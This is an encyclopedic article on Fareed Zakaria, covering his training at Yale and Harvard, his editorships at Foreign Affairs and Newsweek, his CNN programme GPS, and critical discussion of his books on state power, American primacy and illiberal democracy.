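# Fareed Zakaria: career, books and public arguments

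## From Yale and Harvard to CNN and The Washington Post

Fareed Zakaria is an Indian-born American journalist and author who trained as a political scientist. He hosts *Fareed Zakaria GPS*, a weekly programme on world affairs that CNN has broadcast since June 2008, and writes a column for The Washington Post. He was an editor at *Foreign Affairs* in the 1990s and at *Newsweek International* in the 2000s. His books mainly present arguments about how countries gain and lose power and when democracy protects liberty.

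Zakaria was born in Mumbai on 20 January 1964 and grew up among politicians and journalists. His father, Rafiq Zakaria, was an Indian National Congress politician and a scholar of Islam. His mother, Fatima Zakaria, was a journalist who for a time edited the Sunday Times of India. She had earlier worked at a magazine under the novelist and editor Khushwant Singh. Zakaria told the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2024) that Singh in effect taught him to write. Most of what Zakaria has said about his motives in the 1980s and 1990s comes from that interview, so he was recalling them thirty or more years later.

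### Yale and Harvard

Zakaria earned his BA at Yale in 1986. In his second year he became president of the Yale Political Union, a debating society with parties and alliances, like a small parliament. He also edited the Yale Political Monthly. He was right of centre at the time and belonged to the union's Party of the Right. American universities were debating whether to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid, and Zakaria was a prominent opponent of divestment.

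The Yale Political Union put him off a career in politics. He told the podcast Conversations with Tyler that to rise in the union he had to make alliances, promise a little too much and switch sides when it helped him, and that he was good at all of this. "I did not like the person I became in doing it," he said.

Zakaria was still an undergraduate and an intern at the New Republic, a Washington political magazine, when he met Samuel Huntington, the Harvard political scientist who would matter most to his career. Serge Lang, a Yale mathematician, was campaigning to keep Huntington out of the National Academy of Sciences because of his writings on the Vietnam War, and Zakaria went to interview Huntington about it. In *Remembering Samuel Huntington*, a speech he gave at Harvard in November 2010, Zakaria recalled the conversation, though the details of the case had faded. He admired how Huntington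 could put a policy quarrel in a wider theoretical frame. A couple of years later he was working for Huntington as a doctoral student.

Biographies disagree about who supervised the doctorate in government that Zakaria received from Harvard in 1993. Washington Monthly's *Fareed Zakaria and Our Tumultuous World* names Huntington and Joseph Nye, the theorist of "soft power", while other accounts mention Robert Keohane, who studied international institutions. There is no real doubt about Huntington, because Zakaria confirmed that he wrote the dissertation under him in the Cowen interview, published as Conversations with Tyler's *Fareed Zakaria on the Age of Revolutions, the Power of Ideas*. Cook (2010), in *Profs, Pundits Honor Huntington*, also listed Zakaria among the former students who spoke at the Harvard memorial panel.

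The roles of Keohane and Stanley Hoffmann are less clear. Zakaria (2024) dedicates *Věk revolucí*, the Czech edition of his *Age of Revolutions*, to fifteen teachers and mentors, with four Harvard names listed together: Huntington, Hoffmann, Keohane and Nye. The dedication does not distinguish his supervisors from people who helped in other ways. Zakaria told Cowen that he had three advisers, including Huntington, but did not name the other two. They were probably two of Hoffmann, Keohane and Nye.

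The idea for the thesis came partly from Yale, where Zakaria's adviser was the historian Paul Kennedy, who was then writing *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. Zakaria asked why the United States became a great power so long after it became rich, and Princeton University Press published the result in 1998 as *From Wealth to Power*. He has admitted that he framed the argument in the fashionable theory of the time because, as an immigrant, he needed a job. Huntington later praised the book highly, though as Zakaria's supervisor he was not an independent judge. The speakers' agency Leigh Bureau still reproduces the endorsement on its page *From Wealth to Power*.

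Harvard also supported Zakaria through two fellowships. The reference entry *Zakaria, Fareed 1964–* lists him as a reporter and researcher at the New Republic from 1987, a Harvard-MacArthur fellow from 1989 to 1991, and a fellow in 1991–92 of the John M. Olin Institute for Strategic Studies, which Huntington directed. At the institute he was executive coordinator of a project on the changing security environment.

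By then Zakaria had doubts about academic life, and he gave Cowen two reasons. Political science was moving away from the broad historical comparisons he enjoyed and towards game theory and rational choice, which model politics as the decisions of calculating individuals. He also thought he lacked Huntington's discipline. The two men were neighbours on Beacon Hill in Boston and sometimes had coffee in the morning. Huntington went down to his basement at half past six and wrote for three or four hours before taking the subway to Harvard, and he produced a major book every five years or so. Zakaria decided that he needed a job with deadlines.

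### Foreign Affairs

*Foreign Affairs* is the journal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organisation and research institute in New York. Officials and scholars have long used it to argue about American foreign policy in front of one another. Zakaria became its managing editor, the second-ranking post, under the editor James Hoge. (Cowen's introduction to the subject promotes him to editor.)

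Zakaria says the job came out of a lunch in New York with the journalist Walter Isaacson. Huntington had offered to create an assistant professorship for him, half teaching and half helping to run the institute, and Zakaria was delighted. When he told Isaacson about it, Isaacson answered that *Foreign Affairs* needed a managing editor, and that a young academic would balance the editor, who was a much older man and a real journalist. Zakaria repeated that he was about to become a professor at Harvard, and Isaacson repeated that he could be managing editor of *Foreign Affairs*. Zakaria later thought that each of them was voicing the ambitions of his own profession.

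Zakaria went home and noticed that he had started a magazine at school, edited another at Yale and taken every summer job at a magazine or newspaper, so he applied. The other candidates were all over 45, and he had to work hard to be taken seriously. His three advisers told him not to go. He suspects their motives were partly professional, since a scholar's influence continues through students who become scholars.

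The sources differ by a year on when he started. *Zakaria, Fareed 1964–* gives 1993. According to the Center for the Humanities' *Fareed Zakaria*, he held the post for eight years, from the age of 28 until he joined Newsweek in October 2000, which suggests 1992. He turned 29 on 20 January 1993, so if he was 28 when he got the job, he was hired in 1992 or the first weeks of 1993. Either way, he was hired before Harvard had awarded the degree.

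One of his favourite stories dates from this overlap. The office of Tony Lake, Bill Clinton's national security adviser, invited him to the White House to give advice. There were six people at the table, and Zakaria kept wondering whether anyone would notice that he was a foreigner on a student visa. He remembers being a Harvard graduate student at the time. Lake took office only in January 1993, so either Zakaria was both a student and an editor by then, or he has mixed up two different years.

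Hoge and Zakaria redesigned the magazine and took it from four issues a year to six. The old design set every article in the same typeface and gave none precedence, and Zakaria says the magazine had never had a lead essay. He and Hoge wanted one for the redesign, preferably one that would provoke an argument.

They chose Huntington's "The Clash of Civilizations?", which predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures rather than ideologies or economic systems. Zakaria told Cowen that he had not commissioned it. Huntington had sent him a draft for comment some months earlier. When Zakaria told Huntington that he was leaving for New York, against Huntington's advice, he asked whether he could take the draft and publish it. He and his colleagues edited it and put it at the front.

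The magazine's own account is consistent with this. *The Clash at 20*, a 2013 anniversary collection by Rose, Huntington and colleagues, traces the text from a lecture at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, to an occasional paper for the Olin Institute and then to the Summer 1993 issue. It also describes Hoge and Zakaria looking for "something big and controversial" and finding it in Huntington's work at Harvard. So Zakaria did not originate the essay, and he shared the decision to run it with Hoge, but he had the draft and the personal standing to ask for it.

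He may also have contributed to the research behind it. According to the author's note, reprinted by Rose and colleagues, the article came out of an Olin Institute project on American interests in a changing security environment. This is almost certainly the project Zakaria had coordinated in 1991–92. He has since expressed some reservations about the thesis. He told Cowen that Huntington saw that people would fall back on identity once ideology faded, but missed how often states put power ahead of culture.

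Zakaria stayed until 2000 and wrote as well as edited. His interview with Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, drew wide attention for Lee's view that culture decides how nations fare, which Zakaria does not share. He and Hoge edited *The American Encounter* (1997), a collection of 42 essays from the magazine's archive. He taught international relations as an adjunct professor at Columbia University, and from 1996 he was a contributing editor of Newsweek.

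When Michael Kinsley, Zakaria's first boss at the New Republic, was starting the online magazine Slate, he asked Zakaria for a foreign affairs column. Zakaria had just promised one to Newsweek, so he offered to write about wine instead. He did so for a short period under the name of George Saintsbury, an English critic and wine lover of an earlier age. He still brought in his usual subject, explaining the British taste for Bordeaux by centuries of tariff policy.

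### Newsweek, Time and the Post

Zakaria became editor of *Newsweek International* in October 2000 and, according to the Carnegie Council's *Fareed Zakaria*, oversaw all the editions that the American news weekly sold abroad. He also wrote a regular column that ran in the United States and abroad. His October 2001 cover story on the roots of the September 11 attacks won more awards than anything else he wrote for *Newsweek* and made him known to people who had never read *Foreign Affairs*.

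A 2003 profile in New York magazine suggested that Zakaria might one day be secretary of state. He told Cowen that he was flattered but did not believe it, because presidents had begun to choose loyal campaigners over the outside intellectuals they had favoured during the Cold War. Administrations offered him lower posts several times, and after he had turned down about three, he concluded that he did not want to work in government. He said he made a poor courtier, and that an official has to give up his own voice for the president's.

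He moved to Time, Newsweek's rival, as editor-at-large in August 2010. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Fareed Zakaria*, a text updated in 2010, and the note introducing his Huntington speech that November both give him this title. Some later summaries mistakenly call him a contributing editor at Time, perhaps because he had held that title at Newsweek and later held it at The Atlantic. He wrote a column for Time until 2014, with a short break in August 2012 when Time and CNN suspended him over attribution.

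Zakaria's work in The Washington Post has no clear starting date because the paper often ran his Newsweek columns. The company that published the Post also owned Newsweek until 2010. He kept writing for the Post after he left the magazine, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fareed Zakaria* now describes his column as one of the paper's longest-running.

### Television and GPS

Zakaria first appeared on television as a guest, when George Stephanopoulos invited him onto the Sunday round table of ABC's This Week. He was a regular analyst there from 2002 to 2007 and remembers it as pure fun, but hosting was harder. From 2005 he presented Foreign Exchange, a weekly programme on the public network PBS, which he left in 2007 or 2008 (accounts vary). He thought of himself as a writer who sometimes appeared on screen, and he reckoned that a full transcript of one of his shows would fit on a single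 page of the New York Times. He came to accept television's severe limits by comparing it to haiku, and he thought that someone who used those limits well could reach an audience that print does not. Even so, he told Conversations with Tyler that he ranks television and his column as "trivia" next to books.

CNN launched *Fareed Zakaria GPS* ("Global Public Square") on 1 June 2008. The hour-long programme airs on Sundays at 10 a.m. New York time on CNN and CNN International, with a repeat the same day and a podcast version. Guests have included Barack Obama, Vladimir Putin, Narendra Modi, Emmanuel Macron and Benjamin Netanyahu.

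The 16 August 2026 transcript of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2026) shows how an ordinary week works. The programme opened with "My Take", a scripted commentary that, with the headlines, filled about the first eight minutes. Saudi Arabia and Turkey, until recently bitter rivals, had just joined Pakistan in a pact that treats an attack on one as an attack on all. Zakaria attributed this to declining trust in Donald Trump's word. He cited a tally showing that Trump had said at least 38 times by mid-June that a deal with Iran was close or that Iran badly wanted one, and he pointed to Trump's reversals over American troops in Germany and Poland. He then listed ways allies were protecting themselves, such as Denmark choosing a Franco-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot and the Dutch central bank moving to a European cloud provider. He closed with a story from the Cuban missile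 crisis, when Charles de Gaulle declined to look at the photographic evidence because the American president's word was enough for him. Immediately afterwards, he directed viewers to his website for a link to that week's Post column.

Four interviews followed, each with a single guest:

- David Sanger of the New York Times discussed Iranian threats against Trump and intrusions into American water systems.
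- Jason Kander, a veteran who had helped to evacuate some 400 Afghans, talked about the allies whom the United States left behind.
- Asutosh Padhi, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, said that about 88 per cent of American companies use artificial intelligence somewhere, but that it has made a really meaningful difference to only about 6 per cent.
- Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, described a $600 million effort to prepare workers for job losses from AI, with pilot schemes such as wage insurance.

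Zakaria told Cowen that a segment lasts six or seven minutes, which fits the times in the transcript. Kander's segment began just before 10.19 and was over by about 10.25. That allows perhaps five questions. Nobody on this edition debated anyone else, and Zakaria mostly asked guests to explain and seldom to defend themselves. His own views show in how he framed the discussion. He introduced Raimondo by recalling that globalisation and the internet had set off a backlash in the places they left behind, which is close to the argument of *Age of Revolutions*.

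The hour ended with the "last look", another scripted essay, on Sweden. Zakaria praised the country for cutting its top income tax rate from nearly 90 per cent in the 1980s to 50 per cent and for holding government debt to 36 per cent of national output. He also mentioned that the reforms came with wider inequality and a quarrel over privately run schools. The two scripted pieces took up about a fifth of the hour, so a good part of GPS is a spoken opinion column, with interviews in between.

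Besides his weekly programme, he makes documentary specials for CNN's evening schedule. Some cover American history or foreign leaders, and others profile artists such as Billy Joel and Francis Ford Coppola. A special on American schools that aired in November 2011 shared a Peabody Award, a leading American broadcasting prize, with the weekly programme.

India gave Zakaria the Padma Bhushan, one of its highest civilian awards, in January 2010, and he won a National Magazine Award for his columns the same year. The newspaper India Abroad named him its Person of the Year for 2008 but held the ceremony in March 2009. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, awarded him the Order of Merit in 2022. Older biographies list only Emmy nominations, while the Council on Foreign Relations also lists one win.

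At the end of 2026 Zakaria, 62, still presents GPS and writes for the Post, and CNN sends a daily newsletter, Fareed's Global Briefing, under his name. GPS got a new owner in its nineteenth year when the film and television group Paramount bought CNN's parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery, on 6 October 2026.

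## How countries gain and lose power

Zakaria's thesis and first book were about the gap between a country's resources and its influence. He has written about that gap ever since, in work on Iraq, the growth of China and India, and lately America's allies.

### A strong nation with a weak state

In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), Zakaria starts from the observation that countries usually build large armies and involve themselves in politics abroad soon after they become rich. At the start of the seventeenth century, Sweden had a peasant barter economy. Foreign investment and domestic reforms made it Europe's leading producer of iron and copper, and by 1630 its army was fighting the Habsburgs. Its influence shrank as other economies overtook it. Eighteenth-century statesmen thought it so odd for the Netherlands to be richer than its neighbours yet have little influence that they called this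 "the Dutch disease".

After the Civil War, the United States had the Dutch disease, meaning wealth without matching power. Its economy grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1873 and 1913, against 1.6 per cent in Britain, and by 1885 it had the largest share of world manufacturing. Yet around 1890 its army ranked fourteenth in the world, behind Bulgaria's, and its navy was weaker than Italy's. Britain and France each took over three million square miles of colonies between 1865 and 1890, while the United States acquired Alaska, the Midway Islands and basing rights in Samoa. The libertarian David Gordon repeats these figures from the book without disputing them in *Foreign Policy as Pseudo-Science* (The Mises Review, 1998), though he dislikes almost everything else about Zakaria's argument.

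Zakaria asked why America had not expanded before the 1890s, while historians usually ask why it expanded then. He thought the standard explanations failed because they fitted one decade and not another. William Seward, secretary of state from 1861 to 1869, was as much an expansionist as William McKinley or Theodore Roosevelt, so ideology cannot explain why they succeeded where he failed. Some historians say that the depression of 1893 sent the country looking for export markets, but also that the hard times of the 1870s kept it from expanding.

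Zakaria looked to realism, the school of international relations theory that explains what states do mainly by their relative power. Defensive realists hold that states want security and expand when threatened, while classical realists hold that states want influence and expand when they can. Zakaria thought defensive realism explained very little. A government that wants territory can nearly always find a threat to justify taking it, and since most great powers have been expansionist, most of them would have to count as exceptions to the theory.

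His own version, state-centred realism, keeps the classical assumption but applies it to the strength of the state rather than the nation. When a country's economy grows relative to its rivals', its leaders notice, though often late and suddenly, because a war or a crisis changes their minds more than statistics do. They then want more influence, since a government's aims grow with its means. But a president can use only the money and men that his government can extract from society, and only for purposes the legislature will allow. Zakaria calls this usable part of national power "state power", and he expects countries to expand when it rises. Amr Sabet, who reviewed the book in the American Journal of Islamic Social Sciences, lists four things that determine state power: how much the state takes on, how independent it is of private interests, how united it is, and how much it can raise.

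In the 1870s the American state did badly on most of these. The federal bureaucracy was tiny, and Congress had impeached Andrew Johnson for dismissing his own secretary of war. Over the next two decades industrialisation created work that only a national administration could do. The government reformed the civil service and built a modern navy, and the presidency gained power relative to Congress. In 1900, without consulting Congress, McKinley sent troops to China to help put down the Boxer uprising.

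### Fifty-four opportunities

To test the two theories, Zakaria collected 54 cases between 1865 and 1908 in which American leaders had a clear opportunity to extend the country's influence. He counted opening diplomatic missions and joining great-power negotiations as expansion, as well as annexing land. According to a 1999 review from the Foundation for Economic Education, the United States expanded in six of the 22 cases before 1889 and in 25 of the 32 after it. Zakaria judged that 15 of the 22 earlier cases fitted state-centred realism, two fitted defensive realism and five were too unclear to call.

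Cuba illustrates the argument. Seward wanted the island and saw an opening late in his term, but gave up because he expected Congress to obstruct him. President Ulysses Grant tried harder and also failed. A defensive realist can also explain the inaction, by saying that the country felt safe, so choosing between the theories requires knowing why the United States didn't act. On Zakaria's reading, the executive was willing and Congress stood in the way. By 1898 McKinley had a stronger presidency and a proper navy, and he went to war with Spain and took Cuba.

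The structure of the state is not the whole explanation. Sabet points out that Zakaria himself partly blames the post-war depression for reducing interest in Cuba. By 1898 the American government had changed, but so had the situation in Cuba, where rebels had been fighting Spain for three years and an American battleship had blown up in Havana harbour.

Gordon called the whole count worthless because Zakaria scores both decisions to expand and decisions not to as support for his theory. That is too hasty, because a theory may predict expansion in one year and restraint in another, provided that somebody can measure the strength of the state without looking at the result. But in these cases the measure and the result are hard to separate. The Senate's refusal to annex a territory is both the outcome Zakaria wants to explain and his evidence that the state was weak. Alan Ryan, the Oxford political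 theorist, made a similar complaint in Times Higher Education's *A theory of growing concerns* (1998). He found the history convincing, especially the feud between Seward and Senator Charles Sumner, but called the theory a "near-tautology". He also noted that Zakaria concedes, in passing, that the theory does not help explain American policy in the 1930s.

Two of the objections concern the evidence more than the logic. The Foundation for Economic Education's reviewer pointed out that President James Polk took a huge territory from Mexico in the 1840s with a federal government far weaker than Grover Cleveland's in the 1880s. Zakaria could answer that Polk had Congress's support, but then "state power" means little more than getting one's way. Sabet objects that, in the book, economic growth creates the need for a professional bureaucracy. National power therefore produces state power, and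 the two variables Zakaria worked to separate are no longer separate.

His best evidence is probably that the United States usually pulled back when it faced real threats and became more active as it grew safer, a pattern on which the theories make opposite predictions. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, highlighted this finding and grouped the book with four others as a new school, "neoclassical realism", whose members start from a country's relative power and then ask how leaders' perceptions and domestic institutions filter its effects. Zakaria never quite explained why states should want more influence than they need for safety. Howl at Pluto's blog post *From Wealth to Power reconsidered* (2011) reexamined the book and found no answer. The motive could be markets, ideology or security, and if it is security, much of his disagreement with the defensive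 realists disappears.

### Iraq

The American state showed its strength after the attacks of September 2001 by raising its defence budget by nearly $50 billion, more than Britain or Germany spent on defence in a year. Zakaria made that comparison in "The Arrogant Empire", a Newsweek cover story dated 24 March 2003, the week the invasion of Iraq began.

Zakaria supported the Iraq war. He said at the time that the Middle East was so dysfunctional that "any stirring of the pot is good". His conditions were that the United Nations sanction the operation and that the United States send about 400,000 troops, far more than the Bush administration sent. Neither was met, and in his cover story he criticized the administration but was still hopeful about the war. He argued that American strength could not by itself explain why so many people feared George W. Bush more than Saddam Hussein, since the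 United States had been the leading power for almost a century without provoking anything similar. He blamed the way the administration treated other countries. But he also predicted that the war would "look better when it is over", that the fighting would be easier than opponents expected, and that the troops would find weapons of mass destruction. The army reached Baghdad within about three weeks, but inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons.

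On 29 November 2001, Zakaria attended a meeting of Middle East analysts in Washington that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, had requested. His attendance briefly made him look like one of the war's planners. Bob Woodward described the meeting in *State of Denial* (2006), and the New York Times reported that it had produced a paper for the president in support of an invasion. Zakaria told the newspaper that he had looked in on what he thought was a brainstorming session and that nobody had mentioned a report. His name was not on the paper, and the Times published a correction. The episode is evidence of little beyond his access to officials, while his public support for the war is better documented.

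He soon turned against the conduct of the occupation. He objected when the Americans disbanded the Iraqi army and bureaucracy, a position consistent with his book on what governments can do without an administrative machine. Yet he supported de-Baathification, the purge of Saddam's party from public life. In March 2007 he opposed the "surge" of extra troops. He wrote that it would work militarily but leave Sunni Arabs, Shia Arabs and Kurds as divided as before, and he proposed pressing for a political settlement while cutting the force to 60,000. He later judged that the surge had succeeded militarily but that the political bargain had not followed, much as he had forecast. He continued to hope that a working Iraqi democracy might become a model for Arab politics, but he concluded that the war had done much more harm than good.

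### The rise of the rest

By 2004 Zakaria thought Washington was focused on the wrong issue. In *The One-Note Superpower* (2004), a column from the World Economic Forum in Davos, he complained that Vice President Dick Cheney had talked about terrorism and not about globalisation, which was continuing regardless. Four years later he wrote a book on this subject.

Zakaria opens *The Post-American World* (2008) by saying that it is about "the rise of everyone else", not America's decline. He counts three great shifts of power in five hundred years: the rise of the West, the rise of the United States, and now "the rise of the rest". He avoided calling the third shift the rise of Asia because growth had spread much further. In 2006 and 2007, 124 countries grew by 4 per cent or more, including over 30 in Africa. The share of people living on a dollar a day or less had fallen from 40 per cent in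 1981 to 18 per cent in 2004, and growth in China alone had lifted more than 400 million people out of poverty. This progress continued through a terrorist attack on New York, two wars and much political turmoil, so he thought the news pages misled people about the state of the world.

Zakaria separates the rise of the rest from American decline by distinguishing between kinds of power. He wrote that there was still only one military superpower, but that power in industry, finance, education and culture was moving away from American dominance. Some of it was passing from states to companies, international bodies and armed groups. A country can grow richer during this shift even as others make more decisions without its approval. He argued that Britain's problem had been economic decline, while America's was political, and that America had to learn to share power and act as something like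 an honest broker. The financial crisis broke out soon after the book was published, and he issued a revised edition in 2011.

Some of his evidence has aged, including the list in the opening pages of the tallest building, the biggest shopping mall and the largest Ferris wheel, all outside the United States. He admits that such lists are arbitrary. His figures could also support the opposite case. A review in the Israeli journal Azure noted that, by Zakaria's own numbers, the United States had as many as 70 per cent of the world's top fifty universities with 5 per cent of the world's people. The review argued that China could not match American competitiveness while limiting political freedom.

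### What counts as power

Robert Kagan and Michael Beckley have made the fullest case for lasting American primacy. Kagan, a historian of American foreign policy, argued in 2012 that the United States still produced about a quarter of the world's output, as it had around 1970, so other countries had risen mostly at the expense of Europe and Japan. He added that many of the rising countries, including India, were friendly to Washington. In *Unrivaled* (2018), Beckley, a political scientist, criticized the use of total output to measure power. He argued that it overstates the power of populous countries, because a large poor population consumes most of what it produces and leaves little for the government to use abroad. As a rough correction, he multiplies total output by output per person. If two countries produce the same amount and one has four times as many people, the more populous one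 scores a quarter as much.

Beckley's argument about China is awkward for Zakaria because it is similar to his own argument in 1998 that national wealth is not the same as usable power.

In "The New China Scare", a 2020 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Zakaria argued that Washington was exaggerating the danger from China, and noted that China had not gone to war since 1979. In March 2021 he compared the F-35 fighter, which he expected to cost American taxpayers $1.7 trillion, with the similar sum that China would spend on its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure, and asked which was the better use of the money. He was treating ports and railways that other governments want as a form of power that a count of military hardware leaves out.

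His essay "The Self-Doubting Superpower", in the January/February 2024 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, at first resembles Kagan's work. According to the magazine's podcast, it argues that most Americans are wrong to think their country is in decline, and that Joe Biden and Donald Trump were wrong to build their foreign policies on the idea that the global order no longer serves American interests. In 2008 Zakaria had urged Americans to make room for others, but now he feared that they would wreck a system that still suited them. The two positions are compatible, though his emphasis has changed considerably. In Dawn's *Zakaria, brilliant, wrong* (2023), a former ambassador to Washington, Delhi and Beijing replied that America had made this world for itself and that the rest of mankind was right to give up on it. The reply matters because, in Zakaria's view, influence depends on other countries'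 consent.

Kagan and Beckley measure power by what a country has, while Zakaria increasingly measures it by what other countries will do for that country. On the first measure the United States has held up well. The International Monetary Fund estimates that in 2024 it produced about 26 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, and China about 17 per cent. Adjusted for China's lower prices, the shares are roughly 15 per cent for the United States and 19 per cent for China. Beckley's formula puts America ahead on both sets of figures, but its lead shrinks from about ten to one at market rates to less than two and a half to one after the adjustment, so whether America is "unrivalled" depends a good deal on which prices are used. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion, 37 per cent of the world total, and estimated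 China's at $314 billion.

The two measures give different results for alliances. NATO has 32 members, and the United States also has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, while China's only formal mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. A count of treaties would show no American decline. Yet the allies Zakaria described on GPS in August 2026 are keeping their treaties but also looking elsewhere for security because they distrust Trump's word. *Is the United States in Decline?*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, predicts that the country will keep most of its main assets, including its secure location, but still treats Trump's return to office as a serious reason for concern.

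Purchases and promises like these could settle the argument better than another year of output figures. If Kagan and Beckley are right, allies will hedge only in cheap and partial ways, because no other country can offer what the United States does, and they will come back when a crisis forces them to choose. Zakaria's view implies that they will keep replacing American weapons and cloud services, and will refuse costly requests over trade or sanctions on China, even while America's share of world output stays near a quarter. A Danish air defence order and the Dutch central bank's cloud contract are early signs in his favour, but two contracts are very little evidence about 32 treaty members. The evidence would be stronger if allies kept buying elsewhere under a president they trusted.

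## Liberty, democracy and backlash

*From Wealth to Power* is about how much a government can do. The year before it came out, Zakaria published an article about what should restrain a government, even one that most voters support. The article made "illiberal democracy" a common term.

### Elections without liberty

On the eve of Bosnia's 1996 elections, the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke worried that a free and fair vote might elect "racists, fascists, separatists" who opposed peace. In *The Rise of Illiberal Democracy*, Zakaria saw the same dilemma in countries from Peru to Pakistan, where voters had elected, and often re-elected, governments that ignored constitutional limits and took away basic rights.

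Following Huntington, Zakaria defines democracy narrowly, calling a country democratic if it chooses its government in open, free and fair elections, however badly that government then behaves. He treats constitutional liberalism as separate from democracy and defines it as the rule of law, a separation of powers, and the liberties of speech, assembly, religion and property. He calls an elected government that does not respect these an illiberal democracy. A liberal autocracy is an unelected government that still respects many of its subjects' rights, as the British did in Hong Kong for decades.

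Zakaria argues that Western Europe had liberal autocracies or at best semi-democracies until the twentieth century. In 1830 Britain allowed barely 2 per cent of its people to vote for one house of Parliament, and the figure reached about 40 per cent only in the 1880s. Most Western countries did not have universal adult suffrage until the late 1940s. A century earlier, most of them already had some freedom to publish and assemble, and courts that could enforce a contract, though these protections served men of property much better than anyone else.

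Zakaria (1997) cited ratings from Freedom House as evidence that elections and liberty were diverging again. Freedom House, an American organisation, at the time scored countries on political rights and on civil liberties, each from 1 (freest) to 7. Zakaria used the political rights score as a rough measure of democracy and the civil liberties score as a rough measure of constitutional liberalism. Among countries between dictatorship and settled democracy, those whose two scores added up to between 5 and 10, half did better on political rights than on civil liberties, up from 22 per cent seven years earlier.

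This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A gap of one point was enough, so a country with a 2 for political rights and a 3 for civil liberties counted as an illiberal democracy, although Freedom House classed such countries as free. A country with two 5s did not count, although it was much less free. If a dictatorship with scores of 6 and 5 held elections, relaxed its censorship and moved to 3 and 4, its people would be freer in both respects, but the number of illiberal democracies would rise by one. Elections spread so fast after 1989 that some of the rise from 22 to 50 per cent probably came from countries like this.

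Zakaria based his advice more on the history than on the numbers. The Wilson Quarterly's *Democracies without Rights* summarised his view that Washington had put too much emphasis on free and fair elections. He wanted the United States to consolidate democracy where it had taken root, and elsewhere to judge governments by how they treated economic, civil and religious liberty.

### Which should come first

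*Foreign Affairs* printed two replies to Zakaria in the spring of 1998. Marc Plattner, co-editor of the Journal of Democracy, argued that liberalism and democracy have a common root. If people are born equal and have rights that no ruler gave them, he reasoned, it is hard to explain why only some of them should vote, which is why the restricted franchises of the nineteenth century did not last. He added that the countries with free elections were overwhelmingly the ones that protected civil liberties. John Shattuck and J. Brian Atwood, who ran human rights policy and foreign aid in the Clinton administration, defended their programmes, which paid for work on courts and civic groups as well as elections. They also denied that autocrats were better at protecting liberty.

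Zakaria's figures cover only the middle group of countries, so Plattner's point about the 1990s does not contradict them. But it weakens Zakaria's advice, because liberal autocracies had nearly died out and a government that put off elections was unlikely to be fostering a free press in the meantime.

In *The Future of Freedom* (2003), Zakaria tried to work out when a country is ready for democracy. He drew on the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, who had found that democracies with an income per head below $1,500 lasted eight years on average, while those above $6,000 rarely collapsed. Zakaria concluded that a country had a good chance if it attempted democracy with an income per head between $3,000 and $6,000, and that it should build markets and courts first. His models included South Korea, Taiwan and Chile, whose dictators had opened the economy and then, under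 pressure from a new middle class, the political system. He made an exception for oil states, because their governments can live on oil revenue without taxing their citizens and so never have to bargain with them.

But Przeworski and Limongi also found that while wealth kept democracies alive, it did not make dictatorships more likely to become democratic. Other scholars have disputed the finding about dictatorships, but if it is right, a poor country under a dictator has no particular reason to expect that growing richer will lead to elections.

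Zakaria had already applied the argument to the Arab states in his October 2001 Newsweek essay, "The Politics of Rage". He blamed neither Islam nor American policy alone for the September 11 attacks. Arab rulers, he wrote, had imported modern goods without modern politics, and by suppressing parties and newspapers they had left the mosque as the main place where opponents could organise. He expected quick elections to help people even less tolerant than the rulers, so he favoured gradual economic and political reform. Zakaria's supporters and critics could both later cite Egypt. Its voters elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood in 2012, and within months he barred the courts from reviewing his decrees. The army then overthrew him and built a harsher autocracy than the one Egyptians had brought down in 2011.

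A hostile reviewer of *The Future of Freedom* in The New Republic accused Zakaria of holding democracy responsible for ethnic violence, poverty, war and terrorism, and of thinking it undesirable for many if not most countries. The last charge is unfair, because he wanted countries to prepare for democracy, not to do without it. Thomas Carothers, who studies democracy aid at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had grouped Zakaria with Huntington and Francis Fukuyama in *Zakaria's Complaint* (2003) as an author of successful "state-of-the-world" articles. He made a better objection in 2007, when he attacked the advice to prepare first as a "sequencing fallacy". He argued that autocrats rarely build independent courts, because such courts would limit their power. South Korea and Taiwan make the approach look reliable only because people picked them out afterwards and forgot the many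 dictators who reformed nothing.

Staffan Lindberg, a Swedish political scientist, went further in *Democracy and Elections in Africa* (2006). He found that civil liberties in African countries tended to improve as they held successive elections, even when the early ones were badly flawed. This nearly reverses Zakaria's order, though countries that manage several elections in a row may have been on their way to more liberty anyway.

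Lindberg later founded V-Dem, an institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy. Its 2025 report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, and only 29 of the democracies were liberal. Freedom House reported the same year that freedom had declined for the nineteenth consecutive year, falling in 60 countries and rising in 34. So Zakaria was right to worry in 1997, when many people in Washington were still celebrating. But V-Dem's classification fits his critics' view better than his. V-Dem calls a country democratic only if it has a good deal of free speech and free association, because elections are not fair contests without them. It therefore classed Hungary under Viktor Orbán as an "electoral autocracy", whereas Zakaria would have called it an illiberal democracy.

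Orbán announced in 2014 that he was building an "illiberal state". He used the majorities he won in elections to weaken the courts and the press, much as one would expect from Zakaria's 1997 article. The courts could do little about him, but he lost the April 2026 election after sixteen years in office.

### America and its referees

In part of *The Future of Freedom*, Zakaria argued that the United States had too much democracy. Congress had opened its committees to the public in the 1970s, and lobbyists had taken advantage of the access. Primaries had taken the choice of candidates away from party leaders, and referendums had tied up much of California's budget. He admired institutions that voters could not easily influence, such as the Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve, and wanted similar institutions to make more decisions.

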